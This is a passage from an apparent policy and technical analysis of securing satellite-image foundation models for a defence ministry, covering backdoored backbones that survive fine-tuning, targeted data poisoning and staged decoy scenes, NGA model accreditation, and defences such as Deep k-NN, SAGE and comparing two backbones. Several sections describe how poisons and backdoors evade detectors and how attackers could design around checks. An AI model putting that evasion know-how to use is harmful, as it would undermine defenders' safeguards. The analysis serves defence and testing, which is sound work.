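The same example suggests that secrecy protects a ministry less against staged scenes than against pixel edits. Someone arranging real vehicles may be unable to reproduce the faint patterns n and m and would have to change s, the vehicle's shape, which both backbones measure. Suppose netting and poles make a truck look halfway like a launcher, so that s is 2. The truck then scores 2 on both backbones, which the adversary could have predicted from any good surrogate. If real backbones behave this way, knowing the exact weights also helps someone staging a scene less than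 the digital experiments imply. Real backbones might still respond differently to particular paint patterns, which would restore some of the advantage of knowing the weights. No published experiment appears to compare how well staged scenes and pixel edits transfer between backbones.

### Costs, and the case for openness

New software is reducing the engineering work. For example, Casterline describes how NVIDIA's GeoNeMo toolkit helps developers build geospatial foundation models as well as adapt existing ones.

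Suitable data may be harder to obtain than computing power. An archive of ordinary colour photographs from drones could not replace Prithvi's six-band training images for every task. When IBM fine-tuned Prithvi and TerraMind using only the red, green and blue bands, performance fell by up to 25% on crop mapping and burn-scar detection. The missing bands probably matter less for recognising vehicles in sharp images. Public models trained on ordinary photographs already do well on such images, so a ministry would need a large, varied archive of its own to be confident of beating them.

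Keeping a backbone private also means losing the free tests that outside researchers run on public models, such as benchmarks and image-corruption tests. A ministry with a private model would have to find the model's weaknesses itself or give cleared outsiders access. It could instead publish a sister model, trained by the same method on public images, for others to test, but that would also give an adversary a good surrogate for the private one.

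IBM and NASA argue for openness on the grounds that scientists in each field can check and improve an open model. IBM also argues that AlphaEarth's closed weights limit customisation and detailed validation on public benchmarks. The point about validation applies to any closed model.

Munsell's main argument for state control is that the intelligence community has more varied data on the Earth than any company and should use it to gain an advantage over other states. If he is right, a national model could be worth building even if its weights leaked. Neither he nor IBM discusses poisoning. Their arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a government could use open models for floods and crops and keep a separate model for launchers.

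### Weights altered before release

Withholding weights prevents an adversary from reading a clean backbone. A separate problem is that someone could tamper with the backbone before the ministry receives it. In a letter reported by Semafor, US senator Tom Cotton warned that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that auditing "produces limited assurances".

Jin and colleagues' experiments support his doubts about auditing models, wherever they come from. They hid a backdoor in five copies of a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned each on clean aerial scenes. Two standard detectors found nothing in the copies before fine-tuning. Afterwards, one detector flagged one copy but did not identify the attacker's chosen class.

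Attempts to remove the backdoor had mixed results. Deleting neurons that clean pictures rarely activate reduced the trigger's success rate from 87% to 60% when done before fine-tuning, and to 20% when done after. But deleting them after fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean scenes from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the accuracy, but the trigger's success rate rose again to 48%. A method called MIMIC, which trains a replacement using a reference model, kept the rate below 4% until the next round of fine-tuning, when it rose to between 7% and 47%. The rate stayed lowest when the reference model was known to be clean, so a trusted copy of the original backbone is valuable. A tool called CLIP-Inspector detected the backdoor in all five CLIP models tested and cut its success rate to about 2%, but it works only on CLIP.

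The attack is less effective on some models, and the attacker has to anticipate the victim's data. In the transfer between two aerial datasets, it succeeded 49% of the time on CLIP and 40% on DINOv2, roughly half its rate on ResNet-50. In a test on images of digits, it succeeded 45% of the time when the victim fine-tuned on the collection the attacker had used, but 0.04% of the time when the victim used a different one. A ministry whose images differ greatly from anything the attacker can obtain may have similar protection.

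Withholding a backbone's weights does not rule out tampering, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it. A backbone adapted from a public model could inherit a backdoor from that model. Training one from random weights avoids that risk, but an insider or contractor could still alter it, and a partner in federated training could return malicious changes.

### Why the country of origin is a separate question

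In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The investigation also examined the models' data and training, and whether the developers had copied American models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

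The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding, so it did not concern satellite-image backbones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the investigation's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work, setting a standard for where models come from, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

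Even a label naming the country of origin may mislead. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the networking company Cisco showing that such labels can hide which earlier models a product was built from.

Excluding Chinese models could reduce the risk that a Chinese developer has tampered with the weights. It could also deny that developer an advantage over other attackers, since the developer may have kept training data and earlier versions that are not in the public file. But a ministry that excluded every foreign model could still use a domestic backbone that its adversary also has, because engineers in China can download Prithvi or ConvNeXt as easily as engineers in the United States.

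| Precaution | Does it stop an adversary from knowing the clean weights? | Does it stop tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding Chinese models | No | Only by the excluded developers |
| Further pretraining a public backbone in private | Partly; no direct test | Uncertain, since backdoors can survive fine-tuning |
| Building a private backbone from random weights | Yes, unless the weights leak | Yes, except by insiders, suppliers or partners |

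The first two columns of protection are inferences from the experiments above. The table omits a bill of materials because it prevents neither problem directly. With one, the ministry would know which backbone a supplier had used, which it needs to know to assess either risk. But if the list leaked, an adversary would also know which public file to download.

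## Model accreditation and checks on training data

A ministry normally tests a model before putting it into service. During testing, it can ask which backbone the model started from and check the training images for poisoning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a programme for this stage, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM.

### The NGA programme

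Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced the programme as a pilot in August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), it covers computer vision and generative AI, and NGA hoped the whole Defense Department would eventually share its standards. Whitworth said the pilot was more about large visual models than language models, and mentioned vision transformers, the type of network used in Prithvi. He also warned of data poisoning in general terms, and SpaceNews quotes him describing "very clever adversaries out there that will confound some of the training data".

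NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Accreditation therefore covers how developers built and tested a model as well as how the model scores. Mark Munsell became responsible for the accreditation pilot when NGA made him its chief AI officer. He has also argued for the national Earth model.

By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models and set criteria for a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and how developers built and tested it. MeriTalk (2025) describes the criteria as covering accuracy, reliability and security compliance. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that one of the accredited models was in use in Maven, NGA's targeting system, and that a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. He promised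 to keep the process "swift and repeatable".

A mistake in a Maven model could reach many people. Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, told Congress that Maven had over 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections.

In 2026 NGA invited companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. Accredited companies could gain an advantage in contract competitions, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That advantage would give suppliers a reason to answer questions about their backbones. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the process was due to end on 21 July. NGA does not appear to have announced which models passed. On 15 July NGA also asked industry about future analytic technologies, but it posted the details only on a classified site, according to Camden's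 *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (2026).

NGA did not mention the origin of a model's backbone, the source of its fine-tuning images or any test for poisoning in its launch notice, and neither did Whitworth when he described the criteria. The criteria may still cover these points, because both descriptions are general. "Security compliance" might include a model's origin, and many published model cards name the training data and the base model. Neither the notice nor the speech reproduces the criteria or the model card.

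An accreditor would also need to know who labelled the images, since clean-label poisoning depends on how the labeller interprets an image. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported that NGA was preparing a large competition for companies to label its data. An outside company's staff may know less about decoys than military analysts do.

Retraining also complicates accreditation. Whitworth described two systems: GAMBLER, which lets units in the field create new image models in hours or days instead of months, and MAPSTER, which gathers their drone images in one place. If units train models on local drone images, a nearby adversary has a good opportunity to stage scenes for the drones to photograph. A 90-day review of each new model would be far too slow. Accreditors could instead approve a training procedure that includes automatic checks on every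 new batch of images, which would fit NGA's emphasis on procedures. Whitworth did not say whether models made in the field need accreditation.

### Why accuracy tests miss a targeted poison

Suppose the ministry's classifier correctly labels 95% of 2,000 test images. One extra mistake would lower that score by 0.05 percentage points, while the standard error of the test is about 0.5 points. The mistake probably would not appear in the score at all, because the adversary is targeting an image that it expects the ministry to take later.

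*SAGE*, an October 2026 study by Han and colleagues, reports that the poisoned networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures was 94.9% whether gradient matching succeeded in 75% of attempts or in all of them.

A larger test helps only a little. If a poison affects one launcher picture in 10,000, a test with 2,000 launcher pictures has about an 18% chance of including an affected one, and the model's mistake on it would look like any other error. Scoring each vehicle type separately is more useful against broader attacks. Jian and Yang's poisons changed the answer for a whole category of pictures, which a ministry could notice with enough test pictures of that category.

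### Comparing an image with its neighbours

The ministry can examine the training images instead of testing the finished model. Deep k-NN computes each image's features, finds the k training images with the most similar features, and flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. A poisoned truck picture whose features closely match a launcher's should have launchers as neighbours, so the method should flag it even though its "truck" label is correct.

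The choice of k affects which images the method flags. In the earlier two-feature example, the trucks were at (0, 0) and (0, 1), the launchers at (4, 0) and (4, 1), and the poison, labelled "truck", at (4, 2.9). With k = 1, the method flags only the poison, whose nearest neighbour is a launcher. With k = 3, it flags all five images. Each clean truck, for instance, has the other clean truck and both launchers as its three nearest neighbours, so the majority label is "launcher".

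A small k can also fail when poisons sit close together. If an attacker places 25 of them around one target, all labelled "truck", the ten nearest neighbours of each may be mostly other poisons, so the check would miss them. Han and colleagues set k to the number of images per class, 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so that genuine images could outnumber the 500 poisons. Military datasets are rarely so balanced. In a set with 50 trucks and several hundred launchers, k = 100 would flag every truck, since at least 51 of its neighbours would be launchers.

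The check is also weaker for a new type of launcher, because there may be no labelled launchers near a poisoned example to show that its label is wrong.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

SAGE uses a small set of images that an expert has individually verified as clean or poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 this set had 22 pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. SAGE then estimates the probability that any other training image is a poison:

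ĝ = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the image's features and those of verified picture j, gⱼ is 1 if that picture is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to a verified poison, 0.6 to a clean truck and 0.5 to a clean launcher. Then ĝ is about 0.94, so SAGE removes the image.

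The features come from a separate ResNet-18 that the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 to give pictures of the same class similar features, because SAGE relies on similarity. The attacker did not use this network when computing the poisons.

The table gives results for 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, including 500 poisoned ones whose pixel values were changed by at most 16. Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so 10% means two successes.

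| Attack | Success without cleaning | Success after Deep k-NN | Success after SAGE | Poisons among images removed by Deep k-NN | Poisons among images removed by SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 10% | 0% | 85 of 273 | 497 of 769 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 176 of 363 | 496 of 832 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 10% | 5% | 39 of 225 | 480 of 897 |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons, while Deep k-NN found 8% to 35% but still stopped most attacks. This may be because the poisons Deep k-NN catches lie most clearly among the target's class, and those probably contribute most to the attacks.

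The gradient-matching results need more caution. In those tests, the networks' accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the pictures. Removing so few pictures should not lower accuracy by five points, so the researchers may have trained the cleaned networks differently, which could explain some of the fall in attack success. This doubt applies less to the two attacks on frozen backbones, where accuracy stayed close to its original level after Deep k-NN.

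Both methods also discard clean images, but far fewer than some alternatives do. EPIC, which needs neither trusted labels nor verified examples, removed about 18% of the training set when the backbone was frozen and about 40% when the victim model was trained from scratch. Losing 40% would be a serious problem for a ministry with only 500 labelled images, because it would have 300 left.

### Where the ministry would find verified poisons

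SAGE's main practical difficulty is finding the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels. If five images in a 500-image set were poisoned, analysts with the same miss rate would find fewer than one on average, even after checking every image. If the attacker used a single poison, as Shafahi and colleagues did against a frozen backbone, SAGE would have no others to find once analysts had found it.

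Because the ministry has the exact backbone, it could instead compute poisons for some of its own launcher pictures and use those as the verified set. Nobody appears to have tested whether these resemble an unknown attacker's poisons closely enough for SAGE to work.

SAGE's performance also depends on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of evenly across the classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 pictures instead of about 200, and it needed around five verified poisons instead of two. They did not test what happens if an expert mistakes a poison for a clean picture. Contaminating less than 1% of the clean reference set was enough to ruin detection in some older defences that rely on one.

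SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found only about half of the poisons. The researchers warn that it may do even worse on images unlike everyday photographs, which include overhead images. An attacker might also evade SAGE by making the poisons less alike, though they would then be somewhat less effective.

Staged scenes are another untested case. If an analyst confirmed that two truck parks were staged, SAGE might find others like them, but it might also remove genuine pictures of unusual truck parks, which the ministry's model needs to learn from.

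### Augmentation as a defence and as a check

Data augmentation needs no verified examples. It made poisoning harder in several of the earlier tests, but attackers regained much of their success by accounting for the augmentation when they computed the poisons.

Augmentation could also help the ministry find poisons, by making several cropped or slightly blurred copies of each training picture and computing the features of each copy. Copies of an ordinary truck should stay near other trucks in feature space, whereas copies of a poison that depends on exact pixel values might move from the launchers back to the trucks. This is an inference from how augmentation weakens poisons, and no direct test supports it. The check should work less well if the attacker has designed the poison to survive cropping, and a staged scene has no fragile pixel pattern to disturb.

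### Comparing two backbones

A poisoned image whose features are close to a launcher's in one backbone may have features closer to an ordinary truck's in another. A ministry with both backbones could look for training images whose nearest neighbours in feature space belong to different classes in the two models.

The comparison would help separate poisons from labelling mistakes. Deep k-NN on the first backbone would flag both the poisoned truck and a real launcher that an analyst had mislabelled "truck". The mislabelled launcher would have launchers as neighbours on both backbones, while the poisoned truck would have them on only the first.

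The ministry could make a similar comparison while the model is in use, without first finding the poison. It would train a classifier head on each backbone using the same images, then send an analyst any new image on which the two classifiers disagreed.

Transfer results offer indirect evidence that a second classifier built on a different backbone would disagree with a poisoned one. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the same Bullseye Polytope poisons succeeded 85% of the time on the known backbone and 8.5% on average on two others. They therefore fooled both the known backbone and another one in at most 8.5% of attempts, so a second classifier would have disagreed with the first in at least nine out of ten successful attacks. Neither Schwarzschild and colleagues nor Han and colleagues measured disagreement directly.

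SAGE complicates the idea slightly. It found nearly all the CIFAR-10 poisons with a network the attacker had not used, so the poisons must have looked at least somewhat unusual in that network. However, the comparison requires only that they were closer to their own class than to the target's, which may still have been true.

Poisons computed on several surrogate networks at once are a more serious problem. Such attacks, including Aghakhani and colleagues', often succeed even on backbones the attacker does not have. If both of the ministry's backbones are public, an adversary can use those exact files as surrogates, and the two classifiers may then give the same wrong answer.

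So the second backbone should be one the adversary does not have. It can be weaker than the first, as long as it can distinguish trucks from launchers reasonably well. Han and colleagues trained their separate network in about 30 minutes on one graphics card, then scanned 50,000 images in four minutes. Their images were tiny, and high-resolution satellite images would take longer. Even so, a private backbone used only for checking could cost much less than a private replacement for Prithvi, and the ministry could keep a strong public model for its main work.

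Comparing two classifiers also creates work, because analysts have to review the images on which the classifiers disagree. If each gets 5% of images wrong, the two could disagree on up to 10%. In a training set of 500 images, that is at most 50, which one analyst could review. Whitworth said NGA sifts through millions of detections a day, and 10% of even one million would be 100,000. The comparison is therefore easier to use on training data, or on a few important vehicle types, than on everything a deployed model processes.

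Comparing two backbones would probably be least effective against staged scenes. A truck disguised with netting and poles should look much the same to both backbones, so they would agree. The comparison is better suited to finding digital edits, which an adversary could make only with access to the image files.

### Testing the checks before deployment

Public weights also help the people who design these checks. Outside researchers can download the backbone a ministry might use, compute poisoned images for a public collection of aerial scenes, and measure how many of them each check finds and how many clean images it flags by mistake.

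The ministry could repeat the test on a copy of its own training set, choosing some of its launcher pictures as targets. It knows the backbone, the training images and the settings, whereas an adversary has to guess at least some of these. Digital poisons made with that knowledge should be at least as effective as an adversary's, provided the ministry's testers are as skilled. The share of poisons that got past the checks and changed the model's answer would be more useful to an accreditor than overall accuracy, although it would not cover staged scenes.

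Publishing a check gives attackers a chance to design around it. Han and colleagues suggest that researchers try to evade the check first, by adding a penalty to the Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching attacks for poisons that resemble the verified ones. Researchers could run this experiment on an Earth-observation backbone with public weights before any ministry relied on the check.
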